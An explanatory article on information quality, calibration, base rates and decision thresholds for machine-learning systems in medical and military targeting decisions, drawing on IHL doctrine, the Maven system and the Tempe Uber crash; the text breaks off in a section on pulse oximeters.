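# Information quality and sufficiency for machine-learning systems in safety-critical and military decisions

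## What information quality and sufficiency mean

Information quality is the degree to which information fits the decision it serves. It matters for machine learning because a system that derives its rules from examples can work as its builders intended and still mislead people if its information is missing, out of date, biased or false. Sufficiency is a further judgement about whether the available information justifies a particular decision, given the consequences of an error and of waiting. Both questions arise wherever such systems inform dangerous choices, including in hospitals, road vehicles, intelligence analysis and military targeting.

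In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at an emergency department, and software scores the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 0 to 1. One input is lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe illness. The lactate result is not back yet, so the software substitutes a typical healthy value of 1. It produces a score of 0.23, and the patient waits. An hour later the result comes back as 4, and the same software now produces a score of 0.77.

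An engineer who inspects the model will find no bug in it, and retraining would not have helped. The remedy was to wait for the blood test, or at least to tell the nurse that it was missing. Silently filling the gap was a design fault in the software around the model. If the true lactate value had been available from the start and the score had still been 0.23, there would be reason to suspect the model itself.

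### The dimensions of quality

Researchers usually break quality into dimensions but have never agreed on the names. In *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies and found 383 different terms. Six dimensions cover most of what a safety-critical decision needs.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. A blood-pressure cuff that reads ten points high on every patient produces inaccurate data, and taking more readings won't help because averaging reduces random scatter but not a constant error. Completeness is the share of needed values that are present. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a table with four records and three input columns, where two missing values out of twelve leave a completeness of 5/6. A weakness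 of this ratio is that it counts every gap equally. The sepsis score lacked the value that mattered most, although that may have been only one value in twenty.

Currency is whether information is still accurate when the decision is made. A medication list can be correct on the day a doctor writes it and wrong after the patient's next operation. Consistency is freedom from contradiction. Schwabe and colleagues give the example of a record that diagnoses kidney stones in a patient who has no kidneys. Credibility is how much a source deserves to be believed. A diagnosis from a specialist who examined the patient is more credible than a guess from a billing code. Provenance is the documented origin of information and of every change since. If an analyst deletes extreme readings from a file and leaves no note, the next user cannot tell that the file ever contained them. The international standard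 on data for machine learning, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), includes these four qualities, but calls currency "currentness" and provenance "traceability".

A record can do well on five of these and fail on the sixth. For example, it can be complete, consistent, well documented, from a trusted source, and accurate when created, but years out of date.

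*On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues, 2025) defines information quality as fitness for a particular purpose. For example, a ten-year-old map still serves a walker who wants to know which slope is steep, because the hills have not moved, but it may fail someone who needs to know what stands on a given street. The trade site Dataversity likewise defines currentness as having data "of the right age in a specific context of use".

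Improving data in one respect can make it worse for a given purpose. Schwabe and colleagues point out that the newest medical coding standard is a poor choice for training data if the hospitals that will use the system have not adopted it. They also note that a model trained only on low-noise measurements may do badly in a clinic where measurements are much noisier, because its training data contained no errors of that kind. Some dimensions of quality, such as the number of missing values, can be measured without knowing how the data will be used, but someone still has to decide whether the result is acceptable for the task.

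Whether information is sufficient also depends on the stakes. The same map of hills may be enough for a walker and far too little for a pilot descending through cloud. The decision threshold, which is how much evidence should trigger action, depends on the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

### Where information enters

Information reaches a machine-learning system, or the people using it, as training and test data, reference data, or live inputs. Training data are the examples the system learns from, and test data are examples held back so that developers can measure its performance. Reference data are stored records that the system or its users treat as established fact, such as maps, patient histories and target databases. Live inputs arrive when the system is used, such as today's heart rate, the current camera frame or a report from an hour ago. Different people usually manage each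 of these three kinds of information, and they may never meet.

Good data at one stage does not make up for bad data at another. Budach and colleagues tested part of this. They took tables of real data, damaged them in controlled ways, and ran fifteen common algorithms with damage to the training data only, the test data only, or both. The damaged test data stood in for poor live inputs.

In the classification tasks, removing values from the training data did surprisingly little harm in most cases. Performance fell faster when values were removed from the data the trained models had to classify, and it ended below that of a rule that always guesses the most common class. Models trained on incomplete data performed better on incomplete inputs than models trained on complete data.

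The researchers marked missing values with a placeholder outside the normal range, such as −1 for a person's age. The models had been trained on clean data without these placeholders, so they treated each placeholder as an ordinary number.

The researchers used small tables and fairly simple models, and they placed the gaps at random. Real gaps are often not random. Schwabe and colleagues cite work on an intensive-care dataset in which the rate of missing values correlated with patients' diagnoses, presumably because doctors order tests for patients they worry about. The exact losses therefore won't carry over to a hospital or a vehicle, but the basic asymmetry probably will.

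Errors in test data can also distort the measurement of a system's performance. When Budach and colleagues put wrong labels on a further 20% of the test examples, they underestimated the models' performance by up to about 10%. Even excellent live inputs would not correct that estimate, and developers might scrap a system that works.

Those experiments did not cover reference data, but the same logic applies. A sharp live image and a good classifier can establish that a building is there, but the claim about who uses it may come from a database. The image leads to a correction only if someone compares it with the database and changes the entry. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) relays unnamed officials' accounts of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to those accounts, the record had not been updated after the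 site changed.

### From inputs to a score

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and most classifiers do this by computing a number. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a publication on military software from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how such a system might identify a missile by how closely an object matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data, without a programmer specifying what a missile looks like.

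The sepsis score shows the arithmetic. In a simple model, each input is multiplied by a weight, and the products are added up. Suppose that the patient's other measurements, together with a fixed constant, contribute −2, and that each unit of lactate adds 0.8:

$$z = -2 + 0.8 \times \text{lactate}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The second formula converts any total into a score between 0 and 1. A lactate of 1 gives z = −1.2 and a score of 0.23; a lactate of 4 gives z = 1.2 and a score of 0.77. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labelled examples as well as possible. A neural network first passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, but often ends with a similar step.

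That procedure doesn't guarantee that 0.77 means a 77% chance of sepsis, even though the squeezing makes the output look like a probability. The score can be read as a probability only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores agree with observed frequencies. To check this, someone collects many patients with scores near 0.77 and counts how many had sepsis. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank. Unless someone has compared such reports with the truth under similar conditions, the commander should read the figure as the strength of a match, not as the probability that the vehicle is a tank.

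Calibration isn't enough by itself, either. If 2% of arriving patients have sepsis, a program that gives every patient a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated overall but doesn't help distinguish those who have sepsis from those who don't. A score can also be calibrated across all patients but badly off for a group such as children, if errors in other groups cancel out the errors in that one.

That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases examined that have the condition being sought. It affects both a system's test results and what its scores mean. Budach and colleagues note that where one class outnumbers another nine to one, always guessing the larger class gives 90% accuracy. To help a model learn a rare condition, developers may deliberately include more cases of it than occur in practice, which Schwabe and colleagues say can be useful. But the scores then reflect the artificial mix.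 Suppose half of the training patients had sepsis and the score was well calibrated for them. A patient's score of 0.77 then corresponds to odds of about 3.3 to 1. In a department where the condition affects 2% of arrivals, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this patient are 3.3 to 49, or a probability of about 6%. This assumes that sick patients look the same in both settings, and that healthy ones do too. The ranking of patients doesn't change, so this patient still ranks above one who scored 0.23, whose risk is about 0.6%.

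A changed base rate is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. A new scanner can cause a shift, as can snow on a road that the training images showed only in summer. In war an opponent may cause one on purpose, and the ICRC warns that deceptive and unpredictable adversaries quickly make training data obsolete. Not every shift lowers performance. When Budach and colleagues moved the test data towards an even balance between classes, most classifiers performed about as well as before and some improved. Users cannot tell from the score alone which kind of shift has occurred.

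Any score also carries two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which statisticians call aleatoric, is chance variation. Among patients with identical measurements, some will deteriorate and others won't, and collecting more records of the same measurements won't show which. The second, called epistemic, is lack of knowledge, such as a lactate result that hasn't arrived or a type of patient absent from the training data. The border between the two depends on what can be measured. Before anyone tests for lactate, a difference in outcome between two outwardly similar patients looks like chance, but the test can explain some of that difference.

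A single score mixes chance variation with lack of knowledge. A score of 0.5 can mean that the model has seen thousands of such patients and half of them fell ill, or that it has seen none and the total happened to fall in the middle. If a clerk types the lactate as 40 instead of 4.0, z becomes 30 and the score is 1 to twelve decimal places, even though someone should have checked the input. In this model, confidence grows with the size of the total, whatever the quality of the evidence behind it. The distinction matters for sufficiency because more information can reduce lack of knowledge, such as whether a building houses a school today, while chance variation remains and has to be weighed.

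### What different systems consume

The weak points depend on the kind of system. A perception system labels what images, radar returns or sound contain. Its problems tend to come from physical conditions, such as glare, fog or a dirty lens, or from scenes that its training examples did not include. A risk score like the one for sepsis uses a table of measurements and history, so missing values and old entries affect it most.

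A language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from a much broader range of text, including websites, books and computer code. In use, it takes in a question and any documents the user supplies. Its answer may draw on those documents or on its training, and the wording often doesn't show which. This makes it unusually hard to check where the information came from and how current it is.

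Data-fusion platforms combine information from several sources to give a fuller picture than any one source could. Much of their input comes from other systems and people. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists the inputs to military software of this type: sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly forces, weather, orders, briefings, social media and chat channels. An error in any of these inputs can reach the platform already presented as a finding. Missing data are also a problem. In the two planning tasks the paper examines, the main obstacle was obtaining the data, much of which was in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

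The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-integration company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The deployment at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box around possible targets. The platform shows these detections on a map with other intelligence, and a user can select one, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Language models let users ask the system questions in ordinary English. It is a decision-support system because a person formally makes the decision.

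Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official put the system's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but its evidence is mostly about speed and manpower, such as a targeting cell of roughly 20 people that matched one of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. None of this evidence measures how often the underlying records were right. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS quotes, promises users "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". That view can be live, in that everyone sees the same screen at the same moment, even if an entry on it is ten years old.

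### The order of work

Judging information for a system like this starts with deciding how much certainty a given action requires, because later checks need a standard to measure against. It then helps to know how missing, outdated and biased inputs usually cause errors in learned systems, since those are the faults to look for. Developers can then compare the training and test data with the conditions in which the system will work, and analysts can grade the reports and databases that it will treat as fact. Both tasks should be done before deployment, though databases need regrading for as long as anyone relies on them.

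Once the system is running, operators check the live inputs. Some uncertainty will remain after these checks, so engineers work out how far it could change the output, and designers find a way to show that range to the person who decides. That person, or the system on their behalf, records what was known, unknown and assumed at the time. In practice, people go back and forth between these steps, and they often return to the database after finding a bad live input. After a failure, investigators work through the steps in reverse, starting from the record if there is one.

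## Deciding how much information is enough

It is best to decide how much evidence an action needs before anyone has seen the evidence. A team that has spent two days on a target and reached 90% confidence will be tempted to conclude that 90% is enough. A sharper photograph can make an analyst more confident that a building is a barracks, but it gives no reason to lower the standard, because bombing the building would be just as bad if it turned out to be a school.

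Some news changes how sure a commander needs to be, because it changes how much harm a mistake would do. If a report arrives that 200 people are sheltering in the building, or that a rocket crew beside it is about to fire, the commander should reconsider the standard. People can agree in advance on a rule for setting the required certainty based on the harm from each kind of mistake, and work out the figures for common cases. Analysts then know how much checking a target needs, and engineers know what score should trigger a software alert.

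### From the costs of error to a threshold

Suppose a commander can either strike a building or hold fire, and the building is an enemy headquarters with probability p and civilian otherwise. Striking a civilian building is a wrong action, and holding fire against a real headquarters is a missed action. The loss from each mistake is how much worse it is than the right choice would have been in the same situation, so correct choices have zero loss.

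If the commander strikes, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C(wrong action). If the commander holds fire, it is p × C(missed action). Striking has the lower expected loss when the first quantity is smaller than the other, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C(\text{wrong action})}{C(\text{wrong action}) + C(\text{missed action})}$$

The threshold is 19/20, or 95%, if a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a miss, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

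The same formula works in medicine, where missing a case is often worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Suppose missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it. The threshold for treatment is then 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier sepsis example, the patient whose risk was about 6% should get treatment, and the one at 0.6% should not.

People who dislike putting numbers on how bad each error is can choose a threshold first and use the formula to find the ratio it implies. A commander who is content with 90% confidence treats a wrong strike as 9 times as bad as a miss, and one who insists on 99% treats it as 99 times as bad. A rough estimate of this ratio is often good enough to start with. Doubling it from 19 to 38 raises the threshold only from 95% to 97.4%, although that nearly halves the chance of error the commander will accept.

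All of this assumes that p is a calibrated probability and not a raw score.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a well-tested detector can leave p far below the threshold, because most of what it examines is harmless. If 100 of the 100,000 buildings in a region are in military use, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 military buildings and 999 civilian ones. Only about 8.3% of the flagged buildings are military, so a force that struck them all would hit about eleven civilian buildings for each military one.

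A building starts at odds of 1 to 999, and a flag multiplies those odds by 90 (the 90% catch rate divided by the 1% false-alarm rate). A 95% threshold means odds of 19 to 1, which would take a multiplier of about 19,000. If a second detector of the same quality, with entirely independent errors, also flagged the building, the probability would rise to about 89%, still below the threshold. Full independence is a generous assumption, because two programs analyzing the same satellite image will often make the same mistake. For a single detector with the same catch rate to reach 95%, it could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian building in 21,000.

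Where people use the detector matters as much as its quality. Inside a fenced compound where other evidence suggests that 1 building in 10 is military, a building that the same detector flags has about a 91% probability of being military.

Trumbull (2025), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a hypothetical drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without further human input. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles, but it also mistakes 10% of school buses for armoured vehicles. If it encounters a hundred school buses for every ten armoured vehicles, about half of its attacks will be on buses. Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, suggests remedies that don't require changing the detector. Operators could fly the drone at night, when a bus is unlikely to have children in it, to reduce the harm from a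 mistake. They could also keep it 500 feet away from schools, where buses usually park, so that it encounters fewer of them. These exclusion zones work only if the operators' list of schools is complete and current.

### What a further check is worth

When p is below the threshold, the commander can also wait and look again. Suppose that p is 90% and the losses are still 19 for a mistaken strike and 1 for a missed action. The expected loss is 0.1 × 19 = 1.9 for striking and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for holding fire. Holding fire is better, but it will usually be a mistake, because nine in ten such buildings are headquarters. Perfect information would let the commander learn the truth before choosing and reduce the loss to zero. It is therefore worth up to 0.9, and no real check can be worth more.

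Real checks can be wrong. Suppose a drone flight gives the right answer 95% of the time, whichever kind of building it is. A favourable result raises p to 99.4% and the commander strikes, while an unfavourable one lowers it to 32% and the commander holds fire. The expected loss is now 0.14, so the flight is worth 0.76. A flight that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because even a favourable result raises p only to 93%, and the commander would hold fire either way.

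Waiting can make sense even above the threshold. At 97%, an immediate strike has an expected loss of 0.57. If an hour's wait would settle the question for certain, the only risk is that the target leaves in the meantime, so waiting is better unless the chance of that exceeds about 59%. A mobile rocket launcher might well be gone in an hour. A building will still be there, but the people the attacker wants to hit may have left it, or its military use may have ended.

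Whether information is sufficient depends both on reaching a high enough probability and on whether a worthwhile check remains undone. The law of attack has separate rules on these two points.

### Doubt and verification in the law of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. Its main targeting rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The treaty's provisions on doubt bind 174 states, according to *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Schmitt, 2023). The United States is not one of them, but it accepts many of the Protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

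Attackers may target only military objectives. Under article 52(2), an object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The test applies to present circumstances and, where there is evidence of it, intended future use. A record that soldiers once occupied a building is not enough to meet it.

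Under article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) applies a similar rule to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether such an object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not.

Read literally, these articles forbid an attack whenever any doubt remains, but states have not applied them that way. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) examines the records of the conference that drafted the Protocol. Australia proposed keeping the presumption about persons until someone had "otherwise established" their status. Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed keeping it until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates adopted neither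 proposal and left the degree of doubt open. Britain's military manual applies the rule only to "substantial doubt" and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. There is more agreement that speculation alone can never justify an attack.

Article 57 adds a duty to investigate. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian (quoted by the legal scholar Haque at Just Security). Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Voss (2025) points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that, under the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, decision-makers are to call for more information "even if there is only slight doubt", and to order further reconnaissance if necessary. Doubt too small to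 forbid an attack can therefore still oblige the attacker to check again, much as a commander at 97% may have good reason to wait.

The duty to verify also limits how far a commander can rely on software. The ICRC considers that someone who uses only one decision-support output to judge whether an object is a military objective has probably not met the obligation to assess all available sources. It also notes that militaries recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

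Courts judge commanders by the information available at the time, not by what came to light later. In its 2003 Galić judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the attacker's information, could reasonably have believed that the person under attack was a combatant. This test protects an honest commander who made reasonable checks and was deceived, but not one who avoided looking, because the relevant information includes what combatants "reasonably should have" had, as Trumbull puts it. Voss cites the military manuals of several states that tell commanders to obtain the best possible intelligence. She also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor, which wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets.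 For anyone who relies on a target database, part of the duty therefore applies long before a particular strike, when someone decides how often to recheck the entries.

### The American position

The United States long resisted a presumption of civilian status, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that customary law contained one. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a summary from the American Society of International Law, quotes the reasons, which were that such a presumption might require more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians.

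The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described a "legal duty" to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The revised Manual names civilian schools among the objects presumed to be protected.

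The presumption is a starting point, and the same revision lets commanders attack "even if they have some doubt". They must decide in good faith on the information available, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians. The Manual contains no fixed standard of evidence or proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Under the Manual, speculation is not enough; for example, being a man of military age does not by itself make someone a target.

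The revision also added a list of feasible precautions, several of which concern the quality of information. Commanders can review how accurate and reliable the supporting information is, check the target's location against no-strike lists, and gather more information, for instance by sending a drone to look at the target. They can also review previously approved targets at reasonable intervals to see whether the enemy still uses them.

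Critics attacked the change from both directions. Charles Dunlap argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that it could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, objected to calling the rule a presumption. Schmitt welcomed the revision but conceded that the word "presumption" might make US forces too cautious. Two members of Congress, on the other hand, had complained that the Manual asks for "feasible precautions" when the duty is to take all feasible precautions, and the Pentagon did not change that wording. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, considered the change in legal interpretation significant but thought it left confusion about how to implement it.

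The 2023 text appears to be current. In late November 2026, none of the twelve newest articles on Just Security's *Law of War Manual* page reported a further revision, though that is weak evidence. In a June 2026 report, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, still listed its 2023 instruction on reducing civilian harm among the relevant guidance. But staff and funding for that work remained at reduced levels at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and leaders had not decided its future scope.

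### Fixed thresholds, sliding scales and reasonable commanders

Since the law doesn't say how much doubt is too much, lawyers and philosophers have argued about how to set the limit. A government can fix a standard as policy. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) examines the best-known case, President Obama's 2013 requirement of "near certainty" that strikes outside declared war zones would cause no civilian casualties. The policy also required near certainty about the target. A fixed standard is easy to teach, and reviewers can check whether people followed it. It is also harder to lower under pressure, such as when a valuable target is about to move.

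The strongest argument for a fixed minimum, however, is the moral one in Haque's *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012). If the required certainty depends only on how bad each possible mistake would be, a sufficiently valuable target can push it below 50%. Suppose letting an enemy leader escape is four times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake. The threshold formula then gives 20%, which would allow a soldier to deliberately kill someone who is 80% likely to be a civilian. Haque considers this plainly unacceptable, because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death.

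Haque's alternative is a minimum standard of reasonable belief, with stricter requirements in some cases. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against and be solid enough to justify forming a belief at all. If three armed men pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. Reasonable belief is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger number of people. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, keeps a minimum standard but sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. It rejects his further adjustment for the difference between killing and letting die, on the ground that this counts the same moral consideration twice.

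Haque's demand for solid evidence addresses a problem with relying on probability alone, which is that a person can meet the threshold without any evidence specific to him. If 96% of the adult men left in a besieged district are fighters, any one of them meets a 95% threshold before anybody has looked at him. Most people would want some evidence about the man himself, and the US Manual's example of the man of military age supports this view.

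Schmitt and Schauss defend a sliding scale, on which a more valuable target justifies more uncertainty. They express it as an inequality:

$$V_{DE} \cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH} \cdot P_{UH}$$

The left side is the value of the desired military effect times the probability of achieving it. The right side is the value attached to unintended civilian harm times the probability of causing it. They break the probability of the effect into three factors: correct identification of the target (p), the weapon doing the intended damage, and the strength of the link between that damage and the wider effect (N). The probability of unintended harm is 1 − p times the probability that the weapon does its damage. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy the building whoever is inside, that factor cancels out, leaving

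$$p > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{UH} + N \cdot V_{DE}}$$

This is the earlier threshold formula with N × V_DE as the cost of a missed action. If a deputy would quickly replace a dead commander, so that N is only 0.5, a threshold that would be 95% without N rises to 97.4%.

The argument for the scale is that no single number suits every target. A standard strict enough for an apartment block would stop soldiers from firing at a probable rocket launcher in an empty field, while one that suits the launcher would allow reckless attacks on apartment blocks. Schmitt and Schauss also point out that official guidance already uses a variable standard. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, for example, the acceptable doubt depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause to either side. Schmitt and Schauss don't want anyone to apply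 their formula mechanically, and they offer no figures for the values in it.

Schmitt and Schauss also describe a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn that falls between a single number and a continuous scale. Corn borrows the graded standards of US search-and-seizure law. Attackers would need reasonable suspicion for evident military targets, probable cause for objects that normally serve civilians, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. Unconventional targets far from any battlefield would require something close to clear and convincing proof.

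Other lawyers would leave out numbers and grades and ask only whether a reasonable commander would have attacked. This test is closest to how courts and the US Manual now state the law. It also avoids the problems of a required percentage. Commanders can rarely estimate p reliably, and analysts would be tempted to produce whatever percentage the law required. A court can more easily establish whether someone compared a recent image with the target file than whether the evidence amounted to 93% or 96%. But the test gives commanders little guidance before an attack. One expert manual on air and missile warfare, for example, defines too much doubt as the amount that would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

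Software also makes some use of numbers unavoidable. A detector flags buildings that score above a threshold, and whoever set that threshold chose a trade-off between false alarms and misses, perhaps without realizing it. It is better to set the threshold openly, based on a stated judgment of how harmful each kind of error would be, and to leave the decision to attack to a person, who must also comply with the law.

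The most defensible rule for that person is probably a fixed minimum level of certainty, with more certainty required when the stakes for civilians are higher. A target's value then can't lower the requirement so far that the victim is probably a civilian. The test for reviewing the decision afterwards is still whether it was reasonable.

### The objection that duties are not costs

Many lawyers would object to comparing harms at all, because the prohibition on attacking civilians applies however large the military gain. A child's life and a destroyed radar also have no common unit, and the attacker, who supplies both figures, has an interest in the result. Delegates to the drafting conference raised similar worries about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Some feared that attackers could overcome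 any protection by claiming a large advantage.

The reply is that the formula applies only when the attacker doesn't know whether the target is civilian, so it doesn't assign a value to attacking known civilians. Any rule that permits attacks despite some doubt will sometimes allow civilians to be killed by mistake. A rule of "substantial doubt" or "reasonable belief" already implies a view of how bad those mistakes are compared with missed targets, and writing that view down lets other people challenge it.

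That answers the complaint about comparing costs, but not Haque's 20% case, where the formula would permit a deliberate attack on someone who is probably a civilian even if the cost estimates were better. The minimum level of certainty has to come from the legal duty itself. The duty to verify must also come from the law, because an attacker who cares little about civilian deaths would calculate that further checks are worth little. Within those limits, the arithmetic is most useful for deciding how much more certainty to demand and which checks to make first.

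### Tolerable failure in safety engineering

Engineers who build dangerous machines face a similar problem and usually settle the number first. For large airliners, designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which by convention means less than one in a billion per flight hour. They agree on that figure before they test the design, so a disappointing result can't quietly become the new standard. (Showing that a learned system meets such a figure is a harder problem, because of the number of tests it takes.)

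They can often set strict limits because a safe fallback exists. A train can stop and a driverless car can usually pull over, so a needless alarm causes only a delay. In the threshold formula, the cost of missed action is therefore low, which pushes the certainty required for carrying on close to 100%. Holding fire can be a safe fallback when the target is a building with no urgent military role, but not when a missile is already on its way to a town. Medicine often lacks a safe fallback too. A patient with untreated sepsis, for example, gets worse while the doctors wait.

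An airliner's failure rate also limits harm per hour of flight across every aircraft of that type, whereas a targeting threshold applies to one decision at a time. This difference matters more as targeting gets faster, and speed is the main benefit that CSIS reports for the Maven system. If a force carries out 100 strikes, each with exactly 95% certainty, it should expect about five to be wrong. If faster software raises the number to 1,000 at the same certainty, it should expect about 50 to be wrong, even though every strike met the threshold. To keep the expected number at five, the force would have to raise the required certainty to 99.5%.

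## How missing, outdated and biased inputs mislead learned systems

The threshold calculations are valid only if the system's probabilities are right. Bad inputs can make them wrong, but a score of 0.96 looks the same on screen whether it is based on a ten-year-old record or this morning's photograph.

Testing often misses faults in the data. Accuracy is an average, so a fault that affects one patient in fifty barely changes it. If the test data come from the same instruments and records as the training data, they usually contain the same fault, and outputs that reproduce it are counted as correct.

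### Values missing for a reason

A lactate result usually exists because a doctor was worried enough to order the test. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those have sepsis, against 8 of the 800 they don't test. Patients with a result, whatever its value, then have a 15% risk of sepsis, compared with 1% for those without one. A model can learn this pattern, which will hold until the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival. Every patient will then have the result that the model associates with a 15% risk, although the overall risk is still 3.8%.

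Such patterns were common in the records of two Boston hospitals studied in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018). For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the mere fact that a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of surviving three years.

Testing the system on patients from the same wards won't expose the fault, because the same doctors ordered their blood tests for the same reasons. The fault tends to appear when the system moves to another hospital. Developers can look for it earlier by training a second model using only a record of which values are missing. If that model does nearly as well as the full one, the full model probably depends more on the doctors' suspicions than on the blood test results.

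### Silent defaults and the Tempe crash

Most software needs a value in every field, so programmers choose a default for missing data. A default inside the normal range, like the sepsis program's lactate of 1, is harder to notice than an impossible value such as an age of −1, because each record looks plausible by itself. People can detect it only by looking at many records together, for instance when 40% of a ward's patients have a lactate of exactly 1.

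Accuracy figures do little to reveal these errors, because most patients don't have sepsis and the few wrongly cleared because of the default barely change the total.

A default can also be an assumption about how something will behave. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

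The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object ("other"), and then switched several times among vehicle, other and bicycle. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It had no typical goal for an "other" object, so without any history it treated the object as stationary, although Herzberg was walking the whole time. The designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

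The software did not predict a collision until about 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had added a one-second pause before emergency responses to avoid needless hard braking, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

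The sensors had supplied enough information. According to the board, Uber later ran the recorded data through a revised version of the software, which recognised a pedestrian and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

Counting correctly labelled objects might not have exposed the fault, because "bicycle" is a fair label for a woman pushing one. A better test tracks one object over time and compares its predicted path with its actual path.

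### Stale records

An outdated record is easy to trust because it was once correct. If 5% of the sites in a database change use every year, only about 60% of the entries left unrevised for ten years will still be correct (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If nine entries in ten are a year old and the rest are ten years old, the whole database is still about 91% accurate. That average doesn't show how reliable an old entry is when a particular decision depends on it.

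If developers take training and test labels from the same outdated database, measured accuracy can be higher than true accuracy, because an image classifier that labels a former barracks as a barracks is scored as correct. Officials' accounts of the Minab strike describe an outdated record of this kind.

Outdated inputs usually show up as errors that become more frequent as records get older, but the date on a record can mislead. A "last modified" date may be the day a technician moved the file to a new system, when nobody checked the site. The useful date is when someone last checked the entry against actual conditions.

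### Sensors that misread some people

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through the skin and compares how much of each comes out. Manufacturers work out how to convert that comparison into an oxygen percentage by testing volunteers whose blood oxygen they also measure directly. Skin pigment absorbs light too, so an oximeter calibrated mostly on light-skinned volunteers can read too high on darker skin.

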